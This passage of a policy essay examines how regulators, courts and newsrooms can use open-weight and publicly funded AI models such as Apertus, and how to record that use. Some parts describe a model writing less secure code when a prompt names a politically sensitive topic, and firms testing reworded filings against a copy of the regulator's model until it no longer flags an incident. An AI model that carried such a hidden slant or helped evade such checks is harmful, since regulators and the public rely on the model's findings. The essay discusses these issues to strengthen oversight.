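Many open-weight models come from companies that oversight bodies check. Meta, for example, released the Llama models, and in September 2025 GSA made them easier for federal agencies to adopt. Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) claims that agencies using Llama can "retain full control over data processing and storage". That is plausible for an agency that runs the model itself. A data protection authority that did so could use Llama while investigating Meta, and Meta could not see its queries or raise the price.

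Meta would still have shaped Llama before releasing it, so the authority should test the model on matched documents that differ only in whether they name Meta or another company, and should keep it away from Meta's own documents. A second open-weight model could easily read those instead, since both can run on the same server at different times. Having the second model reread every filing would add about $2,800 in server rental, plus staff time to test it and settle disagreements between the two.

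Many open-weight models come from abroad, which restricts US agencies' use of them, although American companies have begun to release more. If a regulator runs a Chinese model offline, the Chinese government can't read the regulator's queries or withdraw its copy. But that government could have influenced the model's training, and it could stop the developer from publishing later versions.

Some foreign influence may be an accident of training. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in 2025 that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code in 19% of its tests. The rate rose to 27% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, a politically sensitive subject in China. CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone intended this. Running the model in-house would not have prevented it, because the behaviour came from the weights.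 A regulator that used the model to write software could have introduced the flaws without noticing.

The risk depends on the task. A reviewer can easily check a page that a foreign model points to, but would find it much harder to notice a slant in how the model ranks filings for attention. If an oversight body can't find a strong model whose developer it doesn't oversee and its rivals don't control, it should use the doubtful model only to find passages at first, and test it against a second model before letting it rank filings.

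Open weights also help the companies under review. A company that learns which model the regulator uses can download the same one. It could then reword a disclosure hundreds of times until its copy no longer flagged the incident, and nobody outside the company would know. Commercial models allow this too, but each attempt costs money and leaves a record with the vendor. Fine-tuning on confidential past cases would make the regulator's version differ from the public one, though wording that fooled the public version might still work. Reading a random sample of filings by hand is a better defence, because a company can't test its wording on the reviewers beforehand.

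## Systems in use: publicly funded AI models and computing

Running a model in-house keeps the vendor out of the regulator's daily work, but a company has usually trained the model. A body such as the ICO therefore still lacks a neutral supplier. Universities and public research programmes have begun to fill that role.

Public AI means models or computing that public institutions fund and govern for public purposes rather than for profit. *White Paper on Public AI*, by Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, also requires transparent governance, public accountability, fair access to core components such as data and models, and a clear focus on public functions. A secret model that a ministry trained with tax money would not meet these criteria.

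### Computing, data, models and a service

*Public AI as a democratic countermodel to private dominance*, a summary by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung of a white paper it commissioned, divides AI into computing, data and models. An oversight body also needs a service with log-ins, document search and support, because a published model is only a set of files. Any of these layers can be public while the others are private.

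| Layer | Publicly funded example | What an oversight body would still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Alps, a Swiss supercomputer; the machines of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme | The companies that design the chips |
| Data | The published list of datasets behind Apertus, a Swiss language model | Someone who takes the time to examine it |
| Trained models | Apertus; EuroLLM, a European model | Public money for the next version |
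| Service | A translation tool run by the Swiss canton of Ticino | Whoever runs the servers and can read the queries |

Small bodies would gain most from a shared service. Suppose 50 public bodies with 20 staff each want a model that no company controls. At the prices assumed for the invented regulator, each would pay about $541,000 a year, or 12% of its payroll, to run one alone on a rented server. If one public provider served all 50 with six specialists and four rented servers, each body's share would be about $34,000 a year. Each would still need one of its staff to spend about a quarter of the year testing the tool on its own cases, which would bring its total to about $92,000, or 2% of payroll.

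The risks of sharing, common blind spots and an operator who can see everyone's queries, would grow with the number of bodies.

### Switzerland's Apertus

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released the first version in September 2025. It has two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2026 upgrade. The team had trained the first version on 15 trillion tokens of text. For the upgrade, it trained the small model on 4 trillion more tokens and the large one on 2 trillion more, adding images and audio. The models can now take in 262,144 tokens at once, or nearly 400 pages of a filing. Stored at half a byte per parameter, the small model needs about 4 gigabytes of memory and the large one about 35, so even a small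 newsroom could run one of them.

Outsiders can download the model's weights, training data, code and training recipes, along with copies saved at intermediate stages and the charter of principles that guided its final training. The training data leaves out restrictively licensed material and pages from websites whose owners had opted out of automated collection, even where the team had older copies of those pages.

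This partly solves the problem of hidden training data. A regulator that suspected Apertus of favouring a company could search the training text for the company's name and read the passages that mention it. With most open-weight models, it could only test the finished model. Searching the text would not reveal a hidden trigger phrase unless the regulator knew what to look for.

The ETH Board, which oversees the two universities, gave 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028 to the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. That is modest by industry standards. Computing probably cost the public more. The initiative started with over 10 million hours on specialised chips, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. At the rental price assumed earlier, $30 an hour for eight chips, that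 would be worth about $37 million.

EPFL also lists private funding from industry partnerships and donations, and the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* names Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss state, as a strategic partner. A telecoms regulator that wants to use Apertus on Swisscom's filings should therefore test it for favouritism towards Swisscom, as it would test any vendor's model.

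### How well Apertus performs

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones, whose developers keep the data and code private. One of their tests, RULER, measures how well a model finds and combines facts planted in long texts. At 64,000 tokens, close to the length of a 100-page filing, the small Apertus model scored 67.5% and the large one 71.9%. Google's Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters released in March 2025, scored 85.1%. These scores are for versions that had not yet gone through their last training stages, so the finished models may do better or worse. Still, the gap is in a skill the regulator needs to find a line on page 60.

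The small Apertus model scored 84.8% on questions about scanned documents, well ahead of the other fully open models in the comparison but behind a Chinese open-weight model of the same size, which scored 95.7%.

Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. According to Swissinfo's *Das Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr*, the new version followed instructions better and more often declined to answer when it lacked information. But it still lagged behind commercial models on the criterion Liip considers most important, whether the available sources support every part of an answer. An auditor would probably rank the criteria the same way. Liip has not yet used Apertus in a client's project.

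Apertus is much better at translation, especially between Switzerland's own languages. In one test, bilingual readers scored translations from 0 to 100 without knowing which model produced each one. On translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, the small Apertus model averaged 77, while EuroLLM scored 3.5 and a model from the French company Mistral scored 0. On English to Dutch, EuroLLM beat Apertus by 85 to 74. The readers were the Apertus team and their professional contacts, but the gap on Sursilvan is too large for bias to explain.

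### European, American and Californian projects

The EU has spent more on computing than on models. EuroHPC has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and operates 19 "AI Factories", centres that give researchers and companies supercomputer time and technical help. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium building open models for Europe's languages, began in 2025 with €37.4 million. EuroLLM, a separate project, trained its models on a EuroHPC machine in Barcelona.

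The think tank CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing at 5% to 6%, against roughly 75% for the United States. Tarkowski and Sieker, in *European Public AI Policy Brief*, worry more about the purpose than the amount, and warn that the EU could reinforce its dependence on outside suppliers unless it works out what its investments are meant to make it independent of.

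The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers and teachers time on federal supercomputers, along with computing, software and models from companies. Nvidia pledged contributions worth $30 million and Microsoft $20 million. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that the full programme would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot helps academics study AI, but it does not give enforcement agencies a place to process confidential filings. It also relies on gifts from companies that those agencies check.

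California's plan is closer to what an oversight body would need. *CA SB53*, which the governor signed in September 2025, provides for a public computing cluster named CalCompute. It would be a cloud platform, preferably within the University of California, that the state fully owns and hosts, with staff to run it and train its users. A 14-member consortium must deliver a design by January 1, 2027.

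CalCompute has not yet been built. The consortium cannot form until the legislature approves money for it, and the legislature had approved none by May 2026, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports had no design on file under the entry *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*.

### Which oversight bodies rely on public models

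Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, runs Apertus on its own machines to prepare local political news for a daily newsletter, according to ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026). Its journalists also use an Apertus-based tool to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, tracing what politicians have said over time and looking for statements that conflict with their later actions. This work would otherwise take days of reading. Bajour shares its tools with other news organisations through a publishing platform, We.Publish.

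The tool suits the job well because a journalist can check any contradiction it finds against the transcript, and a missed one leaves her no worse off, provided she doesn't treat an empty search as proof of consistency. The transcripts come from the parliament under scrutiny, but it publishes them, so a later change would be hard to hide. Apertus's developers chose this example for their own announcement, and nobody has published an error rate for it.

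Ticino's computer centre installed its tool so that the canton's staff could have sensitive documents translated in-house, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. Swissinfo reports that the cantonal migration office benefits most. Ticino's administration is not an oversight body, but a court that hears cases in several languages could use the same set-up. India's national auditor also relies on a public university for its model.

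Wider use is hard to measure. Apertus has been downloaded more than four million times, and the head of its user community, Oleg Lavrovsky, knows of at least 70 outside deployments. However, he told Swissinfo that it is still unclear how much practical benefit the model brings.

The service layer may be holding many oversight bodies back. CSCS offers Apertus 1.5 online to its own users and Swiss academics. Anyone can use the version hosted by an organisation called Public AI, which describes itself in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) as the official international deployer of Apertus. An open website is fine for trying out the model, but a court could not put sealed files into it without a contract settling who may read them.

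### The case for a public option, and its price

Supporters of public AI want an alternative to commercial models. Bertelsmann Stiftung's summary sets the goal of always having at least one fully open model comparable to the best commercial ones, so that outsiders can evaluate and reproduce such systems. In its *Public AI Policy Brief*, the foundation asks the EU to support a family of open models, under democratic control, as a shared base for public-interest applications. In the United States, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued since 2023 for an AI public option, a publicly run model that would compete with commercial ones.

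An oversight body could also use a public model as a second opinion. The invented regulator does not use its vendor's model on the vendor's own 20 filings a year. A public model could review those filings alongside staff. It would not need to be the best model available, because people would still read every page.

The strongest objection to relying on Apertus more widely is how far its first version lagged. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds products on Apertus, estimated for Swissinfo that it trailed the best American models by about two years at its release. The best open-weight models trail by four to seven months on most measures. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, attributes some of the gap to openness, because a developer that must publish its data can't use everything its rivals can. Imanol Schlag, one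 of the project's leaders, says Apertus is not meant to compete with the best private models.

Closing the gap would take money that other public projects also want. Apertus already uses a considerable share of Switzerland's public computing for research, and Lavrovsky concedes that the allocation is controversial. The Swiss AI Initiative gave out 8.5 million chip-hours in its third round of large grants alone, according to its *4th Call for Large Projects*. A scientist who wants some of those hours might reasonably ask why the country should train a weaker model when it could download a stronger one.

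CFG proposes a cheaper approach, in which the EU would use its public purchasing, worth about €2 trillion a year, to create demand for European open-weight developers without direct subsidies. Governments could still buy closed models where these are much better than open ones. The approach could strengthen European companies, but it would not give an oversight body a neutral supplier, because European regulators would still supervise those companies.

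A better compromise may be for a public provider to host the strongest open-weight models on public computers and offer Apertus alongside them. The regulator could then use models that are months behind the frontier for ordinary filings, and the fully documented Apertus for cases where the other models' developers have an interest. CFG points out that open-weight models come without the security tools, compliance checks and support that closed vendors supply, and that Europe has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each advanced AI engineering vacancy. Both problems favor one well-staffed provider over 50 struggling ones.

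Public computing also still depends on chips from private companies, and Alps runs on Nvidia processors. In January 2025 the US government announced limits on how many advanced AI chips Switzerland could import, then dropped them four months later. Under such limits, CSCS could have kept running its current model on the chips Alps already has in Lugano, but training the next one would have become harder.

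### When the government that pays is the one under review

Suppose a justice ministry funds a language model and runs it for the courts. A judge reviewing the ministry's decision to deport someone uploads the case file and asks which of the ministry's claims lack support. The ministry's technicians could read that question weeks before the judgment. Officials could shut the service down, as GSA did with Claude on its shared platform, or ask for changes to the next version of the model.

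A change in training would be the hardest to notice. Officials could add the ministry's own guidance to the training text, or choose the people who rate the model's sample answers. The model might then describe a disputed official statistic as settled, and the judge would read a fluent summary that left out the dispute.

Some governments try to influence the output of AI models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his order's definitions of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". China requires chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Both rules apply mainly to companies. A government that owns the developer would not need such a rule to influence its models' output.

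A company may even resist government pressure better than a public laboratory. Anthropic, for example, had other customers and the money to sue when the government banned Claude. A public institute whose budget and board come from the government has fewer means to resist. Its director may also avoid subjects that could annoy the ministry at budget time without being asked to, and nobody outside would see it.

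The risk to an oversight body's independence from using a state AI model depends on how often the body judges the state. A competition authority that reviews mergers seldom rules against the government, so it may lose little independence by using one. Public auditors and administrative courts judge the state every day, so using a ministry's model creates the same conflict of interest as when a data protection authority uses AI from a vendor it supervises.

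Newsrooms also have reason to be careful with state AI tools, because readers may distrust a paper that uses one even if the tool is sound. In April 2023 the American broadcaster NPR stopped posting on Twitter after the company labelled it state-affiliated media. In February 2022 Swiss voters rejected 151 million francs a year in additional media subsidies. Opponents had warned that the money would make journalists dependent on the state. Neither case involved AI, but an editor might turn down a ministry's chatbot for similar reasons.

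Bajour has avoided most of the problem by running Apertus locally. The cantonal politicians it checks also have little influence over the federal institutions that paid for the model. "With Apertus, we know what we're building on", its editor Samuel Hufschmid said. A newspaper investigating the federal research budget would be in a weaker position and should not use Apertus for that story.

### Safeguards against the paymaster

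Being able to leave its provider protects a court better than any promise the provider makes. CFG warns that nobody can recall an open-weight model once its developer has released it, which lets criminals keep their copies but also lets a court keep its own. If the court runs its copy in-house, the ministry can influence the model only through training, including the training of later versions. Several other safeguards could limit that influence.

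| Safeguard | Existing case | What it makes harder | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year funding | Swiss AI Initiative, 2025–2028 | Punishing an unwelcome finding with a sudden cut | The legislature takes the money back, or waits for renewal |
| Separate board | CalCompute's planned consortium | Direct orders from a minister | The government appoints most of the members |
| Published training records | Apertus | Secret changes to the model | Nobody examines the records |
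| Joint ownership across countries | EuroHPC | Pressure from a single government | The owners want the same thing |

Multi-year funding gives less protection from political pressure than it appears to. The US Congress used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead to protect it from such pressure. In July 2025 Congress took back about $1.1 billion it had already approved for the next two years, and within weeks the corporation announced it would close. The Swiss grant runs until 2028, so the people who want it renewed already have a reason to stay on good terms with the government.

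A board's value depends on who appoints it. California's Secretary of Government Operations, who serves the governor, would appoint 8 of the 14 members of the CalCompute consortium, and legislative leaders would appoint the other 6. According to the UC CalCompute Coalition, the members are unpaid and the consortium dissolves once it has delivered its design. The law creates no lasting board, though the design could propose one. A better board for a shared provider would draw most of its members from the provider's users, such as courts and audit offices, and no minister could dismiss any member at will.

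Joint ownership of a model protects best against interference by one government acting alone. A Hungarian or French minister who wanted to change a jointly owned European model would need the other owners to agree, or would have to make the change without their noticing. Joint ownership does less for bodies that oversee the owners collectively. The European Court of Auditors examines the EU's spending, including EuroHPC's accounts, so if it used an EU-funded model it would be like a national auditor using its own government's model. A Swiss or Canadian public model would suit it better, and a national court could likewise prefer a model funded by another country. The court would then be exposed to a foreign government's influence instead of its own government's, which is better in a domestic deportation case but worse in an espionage case.

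Published records are the only safeguard in the table that can reveal pressure after it has worked. Because the Apertus team releases a copy of the model from each stage of its final training, a tester can find out which stage introduced a slant. The tester could write 200 pairs of audit findings that differ only in whether they criticise a federal ministry or a private company, and run them through every copy. If only the last copy softened the findings about the ministry, the tester would know to read the training data from the last stage. The method works only while the team keeps publishing, but a sudden stop would be a warning sign.

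Someone other than the provider should test new versions of the model. Two people could test a new version in about three months. At the salary assumed earlier, this would cost about $116,500, or $2,330 for each of the 50 small bodies. The bodies could pay this into a common fund, like the one proposed for AI auditors, and hire a university in a country that had no part in training the model.

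## Compliance records: disclosing and recording the use of AI

The Apertus team's published records can help a tester find the stage of training at which a slant entered the model, but not whether the slant affected a decision. To judge that, outsiders need to know which tools the oversight body used on a case, what information it gave them and what staff did with the answers.

Disclosure lets the parties, an appeal court or the public see where a tool shaped a decision and contest it, but it doesn't make the decision independent. A regulator that discloses using a vendor's model to read that vendor's filings still has a conflict of interest, although it may now have to defend it.

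The value of disclosure also depends on who receives it. When a court makes a mistake, the losing side has a reason to look for it. But suppose the invented regulator tells a company that AI summarised its filing, and the summary happens to leave out the incident on page 60. The company gains from the mistake and won't complain. Its customers and rivals might, but they never see the summary. So someone outside the case, such as the national audit office, needs to see the records too.

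### Notices, inventories and case records

An oversight body can use a public notice to disclose that AI played a part in what people are reading. For example, the web version of *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025), a report by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), opens with a warning that an AI tool converted the page from a PDF, that no person checked the result, and that the PDF is the official version.

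GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2026) is an inventory of the agency's AI tools. It has ten entries, each with a purpose, expected benefits, a stage of development and general techniques such as "large language model". It names no vendors or model versions, so readers can't tell whether GAO uses a model from a company whose government contracts GAO audits.

A case record covers a single decision. It is the only one of these documents that can help explain why the regulator missed the incident.

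| Item in the record | What it could reveal about the missed incident |
|---|---|
| Model, version and settings | Whether the vendor had just changed the model |
| Standing instructions and the reviewer's questions | Whether anyone asked the model about incidents |
| Documents supplied, with any pages the software failed to read | Whether page 60 reached the model |
| The model's full output, before editing | Whether the summary mentioned the incident |
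| The reviewer's changes, reasons and pages opened | Whether the reviewer saw page 60, or deleted a mention of it |
| Name of the person who signed, and when | Who answers for the decision |

The third item is easy to get wrong. If the document reader stopped at page 50 because the file was too large, the summary could be a fair account of everything the model received and still miss the rest of the filing. The statement of coverage that Ghanem and Al-Bander ask for would note whether the software finished reading the file, which collection the material came from, and why it left anything out. If the coverage is unknown, nobody should use the record to draw conclusions about the whole filing.

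US agencies may need much of this information in court. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry sets out a legal argument that an agency using AI in rulemaking may have to explain how the product was designed, what staff asked it, and how they checked its answers. An agency that kept only the final text would struggle to explain the questions and the checks.

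Software can store nearly all of the record automatically. The text of 10,000 filings of 100 pages each takes up about 3 gigabytes. If reviewers spent two minutes per filing writing down their reasons, 10,000 filings a year would take them 333 hours, or about 0.2 staff-years.

### What tamper-evident storage adds

A regulator that missed a serious incident has a motive to alter its records afterwards, as does a vendor whose model caused the mistake to alter its logs. Tamper-evident storage makes such changes detectable.

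Each evening, the regulator's software could calculate a checksum for each of the day's 40 or so case records, join the checksums in pairs, calculate a new checksum from each pair, and repeat until only one remained. The regulator would send that final checksum and the number of records to the audit office. If anyone later changed even a comma in one record, that record's checksum would change, and so would the final one.

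This method also protects confidentiality. To prove to a court that one record is unaltered, the regulator needs to show only that record and about six other codes, which reveal nothing readable about the other 39 cases. Web browsers already use public logs built on the same principle to help catch false website certificates.

| Where the record comes from | What a later reader can rely on | What could still be wrong |
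|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's own note | What the reviewer claimed at the time of writing | Memory, or a wish to hide something |
| The vendor's log | That the regulator's staff didn't edit it | The vendor may have edited it |
| The regulator's log, with codes held by the audit office | That nobody has changed it since that evening | Someone may have entered false information that day |
| Protected hardware, with codes held by the audit office | Which software produced the output, from which input | Staff may have used another tool elsewhere |

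The middle two rows differ by one grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's evidence scale. None of the four proves that the regulator recorded every use of AI. The audit office can partly check this by comparing the number of records with the number of decisions. If the regulator decided 10,000 filings and recorded AI use in 9,400, it should be able to show that people handled the other 600 without AI.

### How well public bodies follow the rules

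In the United States, the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 requires agencies to keep an inventory of their current and planned uses of AI. The 2025 inventory, updated in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies designated 445 as "high-impact", according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. These totals exclude any uses that agencies left out, so they can't be used to calculate a compliance rate. The inventory also covers tools rather than decisions. Skerry wants agencies to also put a clear disclosure on every document that AI helped to produce.

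The UK has a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in which public bodies explain how and why they use a tool. The government introduced it in November 2021 and made it mandatory across central government in 2024. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) counted 59 published records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, so public bodies had published only about six in the first two and a half years. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, put the total at 125 by April 2026. The latest count, in GOV.UK's index *Document type*, is 155.

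The growth suggests that a mandate works much better than an invitation. It is unknown whether 155 is most of the tools in use or a small part of them. Murray (2026), speaking as a technology minister, told Parliament in *Government Departments* that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in operation. The mandate is a policy, not a law, and the government enforces it through spending controls that require a team to commit to publishing a record before it gets money for a tool. These controls may miss a tool that needs no new money, such as an assistant that a vendor adds to software the body already has.

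The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* makes the strongest claim of compliance, reporting that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every tool within the standard's scope that they had identified by March that year. The claim excludes arm's-length bodies, which include many regulators. These bodies must publish records if they deliver services or deal directly with the public, so the requirement may cover a regulator's chatbot but not software it uses internally to rank filings.

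Some oversight bodies appear in the register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*. The ICO's entries include a chatbot that answers questions about fees. A more consequential entry describes an AI service that suggests wording for inspection reports on children's homes, based on the inspectors' written evidence. If a report seems wrong, the home's manager can learn from such an entry what to ask about, but not which sentences the software proposed.

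GAO has set itself stricter rules, though it has yet to put some of them into practice. Under its August 2026 strategy, any AI system that informs a published finding must have documentation of its data sources, the steps that transformed the data, and any vendor systems involved. Staff must review AI-generated content before using it in audits, ground it in sources they can verify, and disclose it, though the strategy doesn't specify to whom. GAO rates its progress in this area as "foundational", the lowest of three levels, and its chief data officer still has to create the documentation framework. Once the framework exists, the rules should also apply to Galileo, GAO's in-house tool, when auditors use it for findings.

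The US federal courts have only recommendations on their own use of AI. Their interim guidance of July 31, 2025 advises judges and staff to verify everything AI produces and cautions against delegating decisions to it. It also advises them to "consider" whether and to whom they should disclose their use of AI, and to weigh disclosure against confidentiality and other duties (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025). A judge who considers disclosure and decides against it has still followed the guidance.

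### Two court orders withdrawn in 2025

Within days of that guidance, two federal judges had to withdraw rulings that contained AI errors. On July 20, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named parties who weren't in the case, misquoted the law and referred to four people who weren't in the record. On July 23, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a decision in a securities case. The decision contained invented quotations and said that other courts had refused to dismiss cases they had in fact dismissed. Both accounts come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

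Litigants, not the courts, found the errors in the two rulings. In October, three months later and after a senator's inquiry, the judges acknowledged that a law clerk had used Perplexity and an intern had used ChatGPT, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Neither ruling had gone through the chambers' usual review, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors in US court rulings* (2025).

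Wingate replaced his order with a "corrected" version with the same date, removed the original from the public docket and called the mistakes "clerical". He later said he had removed it "to maintain the public's trust", according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*. The opposing lawyers had already read the original, so the removal mainly kept it from everyone else. A witnessed log would have let anyone see that the second order was written later, and a case record would have identified the AI tool on the first day.

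Wingate now requires a second person to review each draft and staff to attach printed copies of the cases it cites, and Neals has put a ban on AI drafting into writing and added several levels of review (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*). Printed cases should expose an invented quotation, but a reviewer would have to read the file to catch an invented plaintiff. Neither judge's measures, as the committee describes them, create a record of when staff use AI.

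### What large audit firms don't measure

Audit firms have used automated tools for longer than most courts have, for instance to search a company's journal entries for unusual transactions. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) reviewed how the six largest UK firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve and monitor such tools. All six tested tools before releasing them, but none formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. Firms that tracked use at all mostly counted the teams using the more popular tools, typically for licensing.

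The firms also generally did not check that their teams used only approved, current tools. They relied on blocking unauthorised downloads and removing old versions from staff computers, which does not stop an auditor from opening a website on a phone. Only two firms stated a tool's limitations in their approval documents, and the others left this to training and guidance. The FRC based these findings on the firms' answers from 2024, so practice may have improved. It issued guidance on documenting AI tools on the same day as the review, and FRC (2025) describes its expectations as "proportionate".

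These firms have large budgets and a regulator that inspects them, yet they could not show whether their tools helped them find more errors. A public auditor with a smaller budget probably can't either. It could start by counting from its case records how many of a tool's warnings staff confirmed, and comparing that each year with the faults found in blind re-reads.

### The Model and System Dossier

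*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes to make records of this kind part of US administrative law. An agency that relied on a new AI system to make rules or decide cases would have to add a "Model and System Dossier" to the official record that courts review. The dossier would describe the system's role, its data, its measured performance, the attacks it had faced in testing, and the plan for monitoring it. It would also list changes to the system, the officials responsible, and the terms agreed with the vendor.

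Under a second rule, when a system undergoes a *material* change, meaning one that significantly alters outcomes, the system's reasoning or who is affected, the agency would have to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its likely effect. Suppose a vendor's update makes the invented regulator's tool flag 7% of filings instead of 10%. Staff would then look closely at 300 fewer filings a year, although nobody had decided to relax the rules. The article would have agencies set thresholds for such changes in advance.

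Courts would then practise "deference to audit". If the agency had produced the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification, a judge would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw. If a vendor claimed trade secrecy, the court could let the challenger's experts examine the material under an order not to publish it.

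The article acknowledges the main objection, that US agencies already spend years on procedure and the dossier could become one more layer. It responds that a single evaluation can serve many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. It accepts that the proposal fails if audit costs rise in step with the complexity of the systems. For the regulator, a dossier that took 400 hours to prepare would add 2.4 minutes per filing in its first year. Three material updates of 100 hours each would raise that to 4.2 minutes, which is still manageable.

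The dossier would list audit rights, access to data and the terms for changing supplier, but the article doesn't ask the agency to state whether it regulates the vendor, which would be a conflict of interest. One more line in the dossier would fix this omission. Choosing an auditor is harder. The article suggests internal units, GAO and inspectors general, with a central body, perhaps in the White House budget office, to review the most important systems. Review by that office would let the president's staff scrutinize a regulator's tools, and since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can no longer protect the heads of such regulators from dismissal as it used to. GAO would be a safer choice because it answers to Congress.

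### Empty notices, exposed drafts and hidden use

A regulator could comply with a simple disclosure rule by printing "we may use AI" on every letter. The statement would be true, but readers couldn't use it to tell which letters AI had drafted. The FRC's warning is more useful because it explains what the tool did and where to find a reliable version.

Disclosing too much detail can also do harm. If the regulator told a company that AI had summarised its filing and that a reviewer had opened only pages 12 and 40 to 44, a dishonest company would learn that the reviewer had not seen the misleading claim on page 60. The UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets bodies withhold information that could prejudice law enforcement or help people game a process. It also protects commercial interests, which a vendor could cite to keep its name or its model's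 weaknesses out of a record, so someone other than the vendor should decide whether the exemption applies.

Judges worry instead that disclosure would expose their first impressions. A judge who asks a model for the best argument against her first impression reveals it, and she might stop asking if the losing side could read the question. The remedy is to give different readers different parts of the record. The public could see which tool the court used and for which task. The parties could see which documents the tool received and any output that the decision relied on. Only an appeal court or an inspector would see the judge's questions, and only if someone had shown a reason to suspect an error.

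Newsrooms should store less, because the police could identify a source if they seized a log of every document a reporter uploaded. An editor could record the tool's name, the task and who checked the result, but not the documents.

Staff who hide their use of AI are the hardest problem, because their use goes unrecorded. According to FedScoop, Neals's intern used AI after Neals had told his staff not to. A written ban is clearer, but staff who then disclose their use of AI are admitting that they broke it. GAO lists unauthorised use among the risks in its strategy, and the Thomson Reuters study of government professionals suggests that such use is common.

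A regulator can reduce the temptation to hide AI use by providing a good approved tool that logs everything automatically, so the record doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. It can also promise not to punish staff who declare their use of outside tools before they sign a decision, while disciplining those who conceal it.

Records can also help expose careless review. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests looking for officials who never overrule the software, or who approve its recommendations faster than anyone could check them. A 100-page filing of 50,000 words takes over three hours to read at 250 words a minute. If a reviewer closed 30 such filings in a day, the log would show that she had relied on the software's summaries. The tool is meant to save some reading, so the regulator should first decide which filings a person must read in full. The audit office could then sample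 100 records a year, at half an hour each, to check whether reviewers had done the required reading.
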